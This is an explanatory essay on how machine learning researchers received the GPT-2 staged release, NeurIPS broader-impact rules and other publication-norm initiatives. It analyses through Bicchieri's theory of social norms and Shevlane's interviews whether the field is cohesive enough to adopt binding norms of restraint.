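# How machine learning researchers received publication-norm initiatives, and what this shows about the field's cohesion

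## How machine learning research is published, and who tried to change it

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs get better at a task by adjusting to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote for each case. Translation software, face recognition and chatbots all use it. Researchers in the field publish fast and post their papers free online, often with the software behind them. Since 2019 an AI company, several conferences and a few industry bodies have tried to establish a publication norm, a shared expectation about what researchers publish or release, when, and with what precautions. All of them wanted researchers to weigh possible harm before publishing. How researchers responded is evidence about whether people who work for hundreds of different employers can hold one another to a rule.

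### Conferences and preprints

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, while many other scientists use journals. The most prestigious general conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Others cover a single specialism, such as CVPR for computer vision. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a University of Oxford doctoral dissertation, Shevlane calls the conference system the most important institutional structure in AI research. The dissertation draws on 42 interviews with members of the research community between 2019 and 2021. They were not a random sample, and Shevlane suspects that the people who agreed to talk cared more than most about risk and publication. That bias matters much more for their opinions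 than for a description of how the conferences work.

Authors submit a short paper, typically about eight pages, to a conference by a fixed deadline. The first author is often a junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last is often a senior researcher who supervised it. Authors can live anywhere and need no university post. Reviewers, who are researchers themselves, read the paper without knowing who wrote it, and the authors do not learn who reviewed it. An area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The program chairs oversee the area chairs and run that year's selection. If the paper is accepted, the conference publishes it on its website, and the authors may present it in a talk or at a poster session.

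Authors are expected to review each other's papers. ICML's 2026 call for papers requires every submission to name a qualified author who will review for the conference. Teams with no qualified author are exempt, but ICML may reject the papers of reviewers who neglect the job. Enforcing a new rule through peer review therefore depends on the same people the rule is meant to bind.

Reviewers judge scientific merit. ICML calls for original and rigorous work, with every claim supported by reproducible experiments or sound theory. According to Shevlane, harm to society had no particular place in this process before the initiatives that began in 2019.

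Many authors upload their paper to arXiv, a free online repository of preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), before a conference decides whether to accept it. Both ICML and NeurIPS permit this. NeurIPS (2026) explains in its *Main Track Handbook* that authors should be able to get a public date-stamp and make their work available promptly, and it instructs reviewers not to look for the preprints. Posting preprints limits what conference organisers can do about a paper they think is dangerous, because anyone may have read it by the time they refuse to publish it.

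### Paper, code and weights

A typical machine learning paper reports an experiment in which researchers change a familiar method, train a model and compare it with earlier models on standard tests. The experiment involves a set of files, and the researchers can share or withhold each one separately.

The code is the software that the authors wrote to train and test the model. Shevlane compares it, from the scientist's point of view, to a biologist's lab notebook. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Most current models are neural networks, which are made of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and training adjusts those strengths until the network does its task well. A large model has billions of these weights. Someone who has the weights and the short program that defines the network's structure can run and alter the model without repeating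 the training. The dataset is the text or images from which the model learned.

What an outsider can do with a model depends on which of these its developers release. A reader who has only the paper must rewrite the software. A reader who also has the code still needs the data and enough computing power, or "compute", to train the model. Shevlane roughly equates a trained model with code plus data plus compute. For a small model, the data and compute may cost almost nothing, so publishing the code comes close to publishing the model. Large models are much more expensive to reproduce. Shevlane estimates that the compute needed to reproduce the largest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would cost roughly $25,000 to $50,000, and cites an estimate of about $5 million for its successor, GPT-3, a year later. As models grew, a laboratory that published its paper but kept its weights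 was therefore withholding something that few others could make for themselves.

Researchers can choose which parts of their work to release, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. It published a paper on the model, the weights of a small version, and code for generating text with that version. It withheld the larger versions' weights, the training code and key parts of the dataset, according to the law professor Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*.

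This was a departure from custom. Researchers ordinarily expect one another to post their code on a site such as GitHub and link to it from the paper. They generally expect the model's weights too if training is expensive, and the dataset if it is new. Reviewers view papers with such links favorably. Conferences encourage this sharing but do not strictly require it. NeurIPS accepts papers without code, but it asks for enough information for others to reproduce the results, which may mean code, data, weights or a description of the computing resources used.

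Exceptions to openness were fairly common before anyone raised concerns about risk. Google's researchers trained models on JFT-300M, an internal collection of labelled images that the company did not share, and Facebook also had private datasets. Researchers were open by default, but they made exceptions for ordinary commercial reasons and could still publish at the conferences.

### Why researchers value openness

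According to Crootof, early leaders of the field deliberately created its norm of openness so that others could evaluate each advance and the field could move forward.

Researchers struggle to evaluate a machine learning paper without its code and model files. A paper may report a model's score on a test, but the best description of a model is the model itself, and other researchers can verify the score only if they can run the model. They also want to build on it, because progress in machine learning comes in small steps spread over many papers, and a group that starts from another group's working code saves weeks. Shevlane borrows an image from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who in 1962 compared science to a crowd of people assembling one jigsaw puzzle, each watching what the others have just put in place.

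Researchers also benefit personally from publishing. Anyone can use the ideas in a conference paper, and its authors can demand only a citation in return, unless they patent the ideas, which few do. Because citations are their reward, authors gain when many people use their work. Company advertisements for research posts also ask for first-author papers at the main conferences, and both companies and universities look at publication records when they decide on promotions. Researchers even plan their working year around submission deadlines.

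Another argument for openness is fairness. Crootof, who favours norms of restraint, concedes that closed publication systematically favours large institutions over small ones and could concentrate control of the technology. A university group that cannot afford to train a large model can study one only if someone else releases it.

Under these conditions, a researcher who follows a precautionary norm and withholds a model loses some credit, makes the paper harder to check and leaves poorer colleagues with less to work on, while the harm avoided is uncertain and would have fallen on strangers. The researcher also has to decide before releasing the model, because they cannot recall it afterward.

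### A large and scattered field

A norm of this kind would have had to reach many separate groups. ICML accepted 1,088 of 4,990 submissions in 2020, according to Synced's *ICML 2020 Announces Accepted Papers* (2020). Shevlane reports that the accepted papers came from nearly 500 organisations. Of these papers, 54% had only academic authors, 8% had only industry authors, and 38% had both.

Google's AI research division had 178 papers at NeurIPS in 2020, more than any university, and Microsoft had 95. But NeurIPS accepted nearly 2,000 papers that year, so even the largest contributor accounted for fewer than one in ten. Many small groups also contributed papers, and some of them could reproduce what the well-known laboratories had built.

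The academic majority also matters because universities have less control over what their researchers publish. A company can order its researchers not to publish something, but Shevlane points out that university departments have little such power over their staff. An agreement among the heads of institutions would therefore not have controlled publication in most of the field without the consent of the researchers themselves.

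The field is much larger than it was in 2020. ICML (2026) received 24,661 submissions to its main track and accepted 6,552, about five times as many submissions and six times as many accepted papers as in 2020. NeurIPS (2025) received 21,575 submissions and needed 21,921 technical reviewers and 641 ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) announced in its October newsletter that the 2026 conference would be held at three sites for the first time, in Sydney, Atlanta and Paris. *Position* (2025), which argues that the AI conference model is unsustainable, found that AI publications had grown almost exponentially over the past decade, while computer science fields such as theory and systems had grown at a fairly steady pace.

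Growth on this scale also means that most people in the field are new to it. ICML had 6,483 participants in 2019, the year of GPT-2, and 20,456 in person at its 2026 meeting in Seoul. Even if every 2019 participant had come back, they would have made up less than a third of those attending in person. Researchers would have had to teach anything they agreed on in 2019 or 2020 to a much larger number of newcomers.

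### Three attempts at change

Governments have sometimes intervened when scientists were about to publish something dangerous. In 2011 a US federal advisory board recommended against publishing two papers on how to make a strain of bird flu spread more easily between mammals, and the government backed the recommendation. After the first computer worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US Department of Defense reportedly urged researchers at Berkeley not to publish the worm's code. Shevlane found no comparable government intervention in AI between 2019 and 2021. The attempts to change how researchers published came from private organisations, whose authority varied widely.

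OpenAI tried to lead by example with its staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it published smaller versions first and larger ones over the following months while it watched for misuse. It also wanted to start a discussion of responsible publication among machine learning researchers, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. But OpenAI had no authority over researchers elsewhere, so the plan depended on their choosing not to train and release an equivalent model.

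In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS required authors to add a broader impact statement, a section on the possible good and bad consequences of the work for society, and began to send some papers to reviewers who assessed them on ethical grounds. A year later they replaced the compulsory section with questions on a checklist. The organisers have real power over anyone who wants to publish at the conference, which includes much of the field because a NeurIPS paper helps a researcher's career. They can reject a paper, but they have no control over preprints on arXiv or model weights on GitHub.

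Industry bodies offered guidance. The best known is the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings technology companies together with academic and civil society groups. It published non-binding recommendations on how researchers, their employers and conferences might handle risky work. An employee of the Partnership repeatedly told Shevlane that it lacked power over what AI researchers choose to do, and that it was reluctant to take a strong position before it had "brought along" the researchers. Another interviewee thought that influence lay elsewhere: "Leverage in this space is being attached to a big computer."

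## What a binding norm is, and what would count as evidence of cohesion

OpenAI, NeurIPS and the Partnership on AI had no power to keep other people's papers and models off the internet. They needed researchers to restrain themselves and to expect the same of their colleagues. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives a precise account of rules that work this way, which she calls social norms, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006).

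### When a rule is a social norm

A social norm, for Bicchieri, is an informal rule. People who break one may meet with anything from gossip to ostracism, though some groups do not punish breaches at all. In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book, she defines the term for a given population and a given type of situation. A rule is a social norm there if enough people meet these conditions:

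- They know that the rule exists and applies to situations of that type.
- They prefer to follow it, provided that they expect enough other people to follow it (an empirical expectation).
- Their preference also depends on believing that enough people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people must believe, in addition, that others may reward or punish them.

Bicchieri and Sontuoso's *Game theoretic accounts of norms* describes the empirical expectation as a first-order belief about what others will do, and the normative expectation as a second-order belief about what others think people ought to do. For both, how many people count as "enough" varies from person to person, and each person acts on a possibly mistaken estimate of what others do and think.

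Social norms matter where people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose two laboratories have each trained a model that criminals could misuse, and the payoffs are those in Bicchieri's version of the game. If both withhold their models, each gets 3. If only one releases its model, that laboratory gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both release, each gets 1. A laboratory that cares only about these payoffs will release its model whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other withholds and 1 instead of 0 if the other releases. Both laboratories therefore get 1, when they could have had 3 by withholding.

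People who follow a norm of restraint rank the outcomes differently. They like joint restraint best, then joint release, then releasing alone, then withholding alone. Their best choice now depends on p, the probability they assign to the other laboratory withholding. If the four outcomes have the illustrative values 4, 3, 2 and 1, withholding is worth 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, and releasing is worth 2p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − p. Withholding is better only if p is greater than one half.

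Norms are fragile because they depend on expectations. Bicchieri notes that when people play such games repeatedly in experiments, cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect. Researchers who sincerely support restraint may likewise release a model after another group has released a similar one.

On Bicchieri's account, a norm can also exist while few people follow it, because many would follow it if they thought others would. Shevlane found that researchers who opposed new publication rules argued that restraint was futile because somebody else would soon build the same thing. They seldom argued that AI was harmless. In Bicchieri's terms, these researchers lacked the empirical expectation that others would comply, and they might have complied if they had had it.

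A norm is binding if members of a community follow it even when they disagree with it or are worse off for following it, because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. Cohesion here means a research community's ability to form and keep binding norms. A community can lack this ability even if its researchers are friendly, collaborate widely and share most of their opinions.

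### Habits, orders and shared interests

Habit and moral conviction can produce the same behaviour as a norm. Bicchieri brushes her teeth out of habit, whether or not she expects others to, and a researcher may keep careful records of experiments for equally private reasons. Moral conviction can also be independent of what others do, as when a scientist would refuse to build a surveillance tool even if every colleague built one. A field with many such scientists would show a good deal of restraint without having a norm.

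Another is an order from someone with power. Companies can instruct their staff, as a European PhD student told Shevlane, imagining an employer's words: "I'm paying you $200,000 a year, this is the least you can do". A conference that rejects papers for lacking a required section has similar power over authors. Authors who supply the section have shown that they want to publish there. The rule becomes a norm only when researchers begin to expect one another to follow it, and the best time to check is after the organisers have dropped the penalty.

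People may also act alike because it suits each of them. Drivers keep to the same side of the road for their own safety, and Bicchieri calls such arrangements conventions. Nobody is tempted to break a convention, which distinguishes it from a social norm. Laboratories that keep models private to protect their products have an even simpler motive, since each would do so whatever the others did.

The chip maker NVIDIA is a harder case. In August 2019 it published a paper and training code for Megatron, but not the model's weights. Megatron was a language model with 8.3 billion weights, more than five times as many as the largest GPT-2. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that NVIDIA wanted to avoid bad publicity after OpenAI had voiced concern about GPT-2. This is an outsider's account of NVIDIA's motive, but suppose it is correct and publicity was the only consideration.

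A firm that withholds a model for fear of criticism may still be following a norm, since Bicchieri allows that some people comply only because others may punish them. This depends on who would criticise the firm and whether its decision would change if its peers acted differently. If other laboratories began releasing similar models while journalists still attacked any firm that did so, a firm following a norm among researchers would lose its reason to withhold, but a firm afraid only of the press would keep withholding. If journalists lost interest while other laboratories kept withholding and expected their peers to do the same, the first firm would still withhold and the second would release.

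If NVIDIA made its decision because it feared bad publicity, it was responding to pressure from outside the field, unless the publicity it feared was the disapproval of other researchers. Only in that case would the decision be evidence of cohesion. OpenAI may still have helped create the outside pressure by speaking publicly about misuse, but that would show influence over journalists and corporate press offices rather than over researchers.

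### From failed initiatives to a lack of cohesion

The history of the initiatives invites the following argument:

1. The people behind them asked machine learning researchers to adopt a binding norm.
2. A cohesive field would have adopted it.
3. Machine learning researchers did not adopt it.
4. Machine learning therefore lacks cohesion.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but all three are open to dispute.

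Researchers may not have received a definite request for a workable norm. OpenAI called its GPT-2 decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. The norm may also have been badly designed, in which case researchers who rejected it might have accepted a better one. Shevlane argues that the designers of all these schemes began with what they could control and worked back to the risks. OpenAI could withhold weights, so it concentrated on the danger of releasing them. Conference organisers already had peer review, so they examined papers one at a time, although AI usually affects society through the combined results of many papers.

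A cohesive field might also have rejected a norm because the risk was too small to justify the burden. OpenAI reported in November 2019 that the machine-written disinformation it had feared on public platforms had not yet appeared. If there was little harm to prevent, the laboratories were not in a Prisoner's Dilemma and had nothing to gain from joint restraint. Some OpenAI staff still supported staged release because they wanted researchers to practise caution on GPT-2 and be ready for more dangerous systems later. The dispute is therefore partly about whether a community should adopt a burdensome norm before the danger is clear. A cohesive field could decide against it, and researchers who united to defend openness would also be showing cohesion.

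Shevlane judges staged release a partial success, since some groups withheld their models while others released theirs, so it is also too simple to say that researchers did not adopt the norm. The loudest reactions may not represent the field, because researchers who mock a proposal on Twitter are easy to find, while those who quietly accept it may leave no trace. Bicchieri also describes what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which people hide their real opinions because each wrongly believes that the others disagree. Researchers could therefore attack a rule in public that they privately support, or endorse one that they don't care about.

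These objections make a failed initiative weaker evidence of fragmentation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a cohesive field would adopt a well-designed rule against a clear danger with probability 0.8, and a fragmented field with probability 0.1. The rule would then fail with probability 0.2 in the cohesive field and 0.9 in the fragmented one, so a failure multiplies the odds of fragmentation by 4.5. If the rule is clumsy and the danger doubtful, the probabilities of adoption might be 0.2 and 0.05, and a failure multiplies the odds by only about 1.2. A single failure of that kind is almost no evidence of fragmentation, and comparing it with norms the same researchers did adopt is more informative.

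### Five observable signs

Expectations are hard to observe directly, but a binding norm should affect what researchers say and do. The same statements and behavior can also have other causes.

| Sign | What would count as evidence | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Researchers say that people in their field ought to weigh harm before publishing, and accept what this requires in particular cases | Politeness, or support for a principle too vague to cost anything |
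| Deference | A group that doubts the danger holds back because another group has shown restraint | Fear of bad press, or a commercial reason to keep the model private |
| Compliance | Most of the people whom the rule covers do what it requires | Compulsion, self-interest or an empty formality |
| Enforcement | Researchers criticise or reject work that breaks the rule, even when this is awkward or costly for them | Action by organisers or employers without wider support |
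| Persistence | Researchers keep to the rule after the penalty or publicity has gone, and newcomers learn it | Habit, or a form that nobody has removed |

Agreement is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask about it in a survey, but it is weak evidence. Bicchieri gives the example of a society where many people condemn bribery and the law forbids it, yet it is common. Knowing that someone condemns bribes is not enough to predict whether that person will pay one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, her account predicts that people's behaviour will match what they think is right only when they prefer to conform if others do and believe that others will. A researcher can therefore sincerely favour caution in a questionnaire and still publish everything.

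Deference is stronger evidence of cohesion. A group that withholds a model because it believes the model is dangerous would do so without any norm. If a group thinks the danger is exaggerated and still delays release, it gives up something for the sake of a colleague's judgement or the field's expectations, though its reasons still need checking.

Enforcement shows whether researchers hold the normative expectation, since people who think a rule is legitimate usually accept that others may rebuke them for breaking it. Persistence takes the longest to observe, but it matters especially in machine learning because most researchers entered the field after the initiatives began.

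### How much compliance is enough

How much compliance a norm needs depends on its purpose. If 1,000 papers are each required to discuss the effects of the work they report and 900 do, the 100 omissions don't make the other 900 discussions less useful to readers.

Withholding a dangerous model is different, because one release makes it available to everyone. If n groups can replicate the model and each independently withholds it with probability q, the probability that none releases it is qⁿ.

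| Groups able to replicate the model | Probability that each withholds | Probability that none releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

A rule on statements would therefore succeed with 90% compliance, but a rule on withholding would probably fail. If fifty groups could each release a model, each would have to withhold it with a probability of about 0.998 for there to be a 90% chance that none released it.

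Conditional compliance, where researchers withhold only if others do, makes the problem worse. Suppose a researcher in one of the ten groups thinks each of the other nine will withhold with probability 0.9. The probability that all nine will withhold is then only 0.39. If the researcher sees no point in withholding unless everyone else does, and has the threshold of one half from the earlier example, the rational choice is to release. A norm on withholding can therefore fail even when nearly everyone would have followed it if they had been sure the others would.

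Real groups do not decide independently, because they read the same announcements, talk to one another and react to one another's releases. If ten groups each withhold with probability 0.9, the chance that none releases could be as high as 0.9, if they all decide alike, or as low as zero, if every case ends with exactly one group releasing. A cohesive community can improve that chance by deciding together. Shevlane cites a related problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act alone, the one who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to act, so adding members makes a mistake more likely even if all of them mean well.

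The number of capable groups also changes for reasons unrelated to norms. If rising training costs reduce it from fifty to ten, the chance that none releases rises from 0.61 to 0.90 at the same rate of compliance. An observer might wrongly credit the researchers with new discipline. In these figures, any release also counts as total failure, but staged release was meant to buy time, and a few months' delay could still have been useful.

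### The 2019 test

Shevlane's dissertation is the fullest study of whether researchers could coordinate in this way. After OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, other groups had to decide whether to release similar models. Shevlane treats the rest of that year as a test of whether the research community could cooperate to delay the spread of such models or whether the field was "too anarchic in nature".

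His main question is how concern about risk becomes part of a "knowledge-control regime", a term he takes from Stephen Hilgartner's 2017 book on the Human Genome Project. The term means an arrangement that gives people rights and duties over knowledge, such as patents, military classification or a therapist's duty of confidentiality. Some regimes spread knowledge, as the Creative Commons licence does. In machine learning, the main regime is conference publication.

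The term covers more than norms. Besides the release of GPT-2 and the new ethics rules at NeurIPS, Shevlane studied GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own computers and let customers use over the internet. OpenAI could watch for misuse and cut off a customer without asking other researchers to restrain themselves, at least until someone built an equivalent model. It could have done the same in a field with no cohesion.

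Shevlane is largely pessimistic about whether anyone can govern AI research, a secondary question in his dissertation but one he returns to often. He compares the field to Zomia, a mountainous region of Asia whose peoples, according to the political scientist James Scott, arranged their lives to keep states at a distance. They preferred to grow crops such as sweet potatoes, which are underground and hard for a tax collector to seize, rather than rice, which is easy to count and carry away. Shevlane argues that the institutions of machine learning make its researchers similarly difficult to control. Research advances in small steps, so it is hard to single out one paper as dangerous, and the field's many separate groups have few obligations to one another. If he is right, researchers could fail to form a norm because of how their work is organised, even if most of them cared about the risks.

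He based this on 42 interviews with 37 people, most lasting about an hour, and on thousands of tweets and public documents. He met some interviewees at conferences and found others by sending bulk emails to conference-paper authors, most of whom never replied. A few declined because they did not think about such topics and preferred to get on with their research. His interviewees' likely interest in risk biased the evidence in one direction. Several also seemed to regard him almost as a journalist and defended the existing system, which biased it in the other direction, and nobody can say which bias was stronger.

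Shevlane also had a stake in the subject. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI while writing the dissertation, and he helped write a guide for authors on the NeurIPS impact statements, one of the schemes he assesses. In April 2022 he joined DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. He says that both companies have commercial interests in the technologies he discusses, that four of his interviewees worked for DeepMind or elsewhere in Alphabet, and that he finished the draft before he joined but added to it afterwards. The connection is most relevant to his closing proposal that companies keep more of their discoveries secret under government regulation while academics concentrate on understanding AI systems. It is less relevant to his account of who released which model in 2019, since the releases were public.

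## Whether researchers agreed: reactions to GPT-2 and survey answers

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, and within days researchers were arguing in public about its decision to withhold the largest version. Jeremy Howard, who had co-founded the AI company fast.ai and helped develop some of the methods behind such models, described the reaction in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). He called the response of academics in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language, "largely (but not exclusively) negative". Looking back on the year, CSET recalled criticism from many machine learning researchers, whose cooperation OpenAI needed, and a mostly positive response from people who worked on AI policy.

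### How large an advance GPT-2 was

Many critics thought GPT-2 too ordinary to deserve special treatment. In a blog post that Zeus News carried, the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton called GPT-2 good work, but thought any of tens of equally strong groups might have produced it within a month or two, so he could not see what OpenAI would achieve by keeping it private. Another researcher, whose tweet Shevlane quotes, joked "So it's dangerous now" after noting that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by only 0.8.

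The score is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text, with lower scores being better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored 17.48, against 18.3 for the previous best model. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied with a different test in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. On LAMBADA, where a model must use a long passage to predict a word, GPT-2 scored 8.6, against a previous best of 99. Humans score about 1 to 2. GPT-2 had also beaten the Wikipedia record without special training on those articles, whereas the earlier model had received such training.

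Zelikman and Ryan Lowe, a PhD student at McGill University who had once been an intern at OpenAI, both accepted that the method was not new and that most of the improvement came from more data and computing power. But Lowe also wrote, in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, that a colleague shown one of the model's stories a day before the announcement would not have believed that a machine wrote it. Academics give credit for new methods, but the potential for misuse depends on what a model can do, and that can improve greatly with little change in method.

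Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, doubted the danger for another reason. He told Vincent (2019), a reporter for The Verge, that people who spread fake news seldom need better prose because they can copy and paste from existing stories. Spam filters also check signals such as the sender's internet address, so fluent text alone would not get past them. Miles Brundage, a research scientist at OpenAI, replied that the warning was about increasingly capable text generators in general as well as GPT-2, and that OpenAI should have made the distinction clearer.

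Later events support parts of both positions. By August 2019 OpenAI had looked for malicious use of the versions it had released and found none, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). Around the same time, researchers at Cornell University found that readers judged GPT-2's articles genuine nearly as often as articles from the New York Times. The model could deceive people, but Rao was right that this did not mean propagandists would rush to use it. OpenAI's broader prediction proved more accurate, since a year later the company built the much more capable GPT-3 largely by enlarging the same kind of model.

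### Publicity and early access

Other critics attacked OpenAI's motives. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, creator of the widely used programming library Keras, called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. The Next Web quoted his tweet and a more specific complaint from the NLP researcher Matt Gardner. OpenAI had let journalists try the large model before the announcement if they all agreed to publish on the same day, but Gardner knew of no researcher who had seen it.

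Lipton thought OpenAI might be sincerely worried but also seeking attention, as it had with earlier work. Lowe, who knew some of the people involved and believed them, conceded that outsiders could not verify OpenAI's motives. He argued that the questions OpenAI had raised deserved an answer even if the company was acting out of greed.

Crootof responds to what she calls the pretext problem, the risk that a laboratory will exaggerate a danger to excuse secrecy that serves its own interests. She argues that a laboratory can describe what its system does and explain its reasons without releasing the system, so that others can judge whether those reasons are credible. If they are not, public criticism helps define the norm, and on this view even the hostile reaction to GPT-2 did so.

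Critics can play that role only if they have enough information, so Gardner's complaint about access is more serious than the speculation about motives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of general risks without anything resembling a rigorous assessment. OpenAI later addressed part of this objection. Brundage told Vincent that OpenAI was considering inviting more people to test the model, and by August it had agreements allowing selected research institutions to study the full version.

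Later evidence has not settled what OpenAI's motives were in February 2019. But an October 2022 email, made public in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman and quoted on Willison's blog (2026), shows that releasing a model can also be self-interested. In it, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to the board that the company release a model about as capable as GPT-3 before a rival did. He expected this to discourage others from releasing similarly powerful models and to make it harder for new competitors to raise money. Researchers who distrust a laboratory that withholds a model, on the grounds that it might benefit, have the same reason to distrust one that releases a model.

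### Defences and replication

Several critics argued that withholding GPT-2 would make the public less safe. The EFF said withholding the model stopped independent researchers from studying the risks and looking for ways to reduce them. Howard thought the only practical defence against machine-written disinformation was to use the same tools to identify and counter it, and he expected defenders to do this better if many people had access to them. Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who recreated GPT-2, told MIT Technology Review that large language models were the best available tools for detecting text that the same models had written.

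OpenAI called its decision about GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker, wait for a repair and then publish. EFF rejected the comparison because there was no manufacturer to repair the problem. The weakness was in how people respond to convincing text, which a period of secrecy would not fix.

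But if nobody can issue a fix, publishing the model also has less defensive value. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) compares AI with computer security and concludes that openness probably improves security less in AI. The dispute therefore depends on whether the full model would help people who detect fake text more than people who produce it. By August, several researchers outside OpenAI's partnerships had started work on detection without the full model, so such work was possible, though Cohen may still have been right that withholding the model slowed it.

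Both sides supported giving some outside researchers access to the full model. EFF wanted OpenAI to share it with academics, and Zelikman, who defended the decision to withhold it, thought it made sense to share it with some non-profit institutions under contract for specific research. OpenAI's partnerships provided a limited form of this access.

Critics also predicted that others would soon build an equivalent model. Howard based his cost estimate on OpenAI's previous model, which had taken eight graphics processors a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed it would need 80 processors for a month. Renting them would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that. He expected another organisation to take at least a couple of months to build an equivalent.

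Governments running propaganda campaigns could easily afford this, while many university groups could not. Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech who also directed machine learning research at Nvidia, told Vincent that OpenAI had put academics at a big disadvantage without stopping any determined, well-funded group. Sam Bowman of New York University said in Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) that the decision slowed researchers and had no real long-term effect on safety.

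OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that others could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give researchers time for discussion. Quick replication would prevent OpenAI from containing the model permanently, but OpenAI could still delay its spread for a while. The delay was short. Cohen and others had recreated GPT-2 by late August, six months after the announcement, and OpenAI released the full version in November. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staged release had not been particularly useful for a model so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent for later ones.

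### Practising before the danger is clear

Huyen's remark about precedent is close to the defenders' main argument. Zelikman wanted researchers to work out expectations and guidelines on examples with limited consequences, to prepare for harder ones. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the field had to start changing its norms while doing so would still "seem like a big joke", or it would not be ready when the change mattered. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said in August that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research and had none, so OpenAI was creating one.

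Some outside researchers supported OpenAI's decision. Kristian Hammond, a professor at Northwestern University, told Axios that it was "amazingly responsible". Howard told the same reporter that OpenAI had done the right thing but communicated it poorly. In an essay a few days earlier, however, he had said he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

Withholding a fairly harmless model as a rehearsal sacrifices little, but it can make the people who call for it look foolish. OpenAI had given two reasons for withholding GPT-2: it feared misuse and wanted to try out a new practice. Newspaper headlines focused on the first. Vincent reported that researchers began joking about breakthroughs of their own that were too dangerous to share. When a reader defended OpenAI in the comments under his post, Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to begin a serious discussion.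 If a laboratory warns about a model that turns out to do little harm, researchers may be slower to believe the next warning.

Lowe worried that students who saw famous researchers ridicule OpenAI would learn to dismiss the social effects of their own work. As a master's student, he had easily absorbed such researchers' opinions himself. Most people in the field are recent arrivals, so established researchers can spread contempt for a norm as effectively as they could spread the norm itself.

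The critics nevertheless shared many of OpenAI's concerns. Lipton had regarded machine-written text as a risk since 2015, when he trained models that could fake product reviews in the style of a particular reviewer. Anandkumar called automated misinformation a real threat. EFF wanted independent researchers to reach a consensus before any laboratory made another such decision, and Lowe proposed a workshop at a major conference and a safety checklist for authors. They agreed with OpenAI that researchers should weigh harm before publishing, but many rejected its judgement of GPT-2 and its right to set the terms alone. Their agreement is weak evidence of a shared norm, because people can hold the same principle and still disagree about every case it might apply to.

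### Why researchers heard a warning as a boast

Companies had kept datasets private for years without a comparable outcry, so a general commitment to openness cannot fully explain the anger at OpenAI. Shevlane attributes part of that anger to how scientists earn credit.

To justify withholding a model, a laboratory must argue that the model can do something harmful that freely available models cannot. But researchers also win recognition by building something new and powerful. When OpenAI warned that GPT-2 posed a new danger, it also implied that GPT-2 was a new achievement, and many other researchers took the warning as a claim to a breakthrough.

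Machine learning researchers were ready to dispute a laboratory's claim to a breakthrough because progress in the field comes in small steps. A DeepMind researcher told Shevlane that the publication system encourages this by giving so much of a paper's credit to its first and last authors. By contrast, he said, nobody publishes a ranking of the engineers who built Gmail, and many people can work together on one large product. Researchers who want credit have little reason to join a project with fifty authors, so advances build up over many small papers from different groups. When one laboratory presents its step as a breakthrough, the other groups feel slighted. University researchers already resented companies for promoting their papers more effectively and collecting more citations.

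This penalizes laboratories that warn others. A laboratory that says nothing about misuse avoids the accusation of boasting and may even win praise. A norm of restraint needs researchers to disapprove of carelessness, but Lowe describes one who thought DeepMind had behaved more responsibly than OpenAI when it announced WaveNet, a model that generated realistic speech, without mentioning ethical implications at all.

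The need to show novelty also limits which dangers a laboratory can discuss. OpenAI concentrated on text generation because earlier models were clearly worse at it. Language models can also help a government sort through intercepted messages, but GPT-2 was little or no better at such tasks than BERT, which Google had already released. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore have done almost nothing to prevent this surveillance. If researchers apply caution only to sudden advances, they will miss dangers that grow gradually across many papers.

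An assessor with no stake in a model's reputation could warn about the model without seeming to boast. EFF made a similar point when it doubted that any single organisation could objectively evaluate the ethical effects of its own work.

### What researchers said in private

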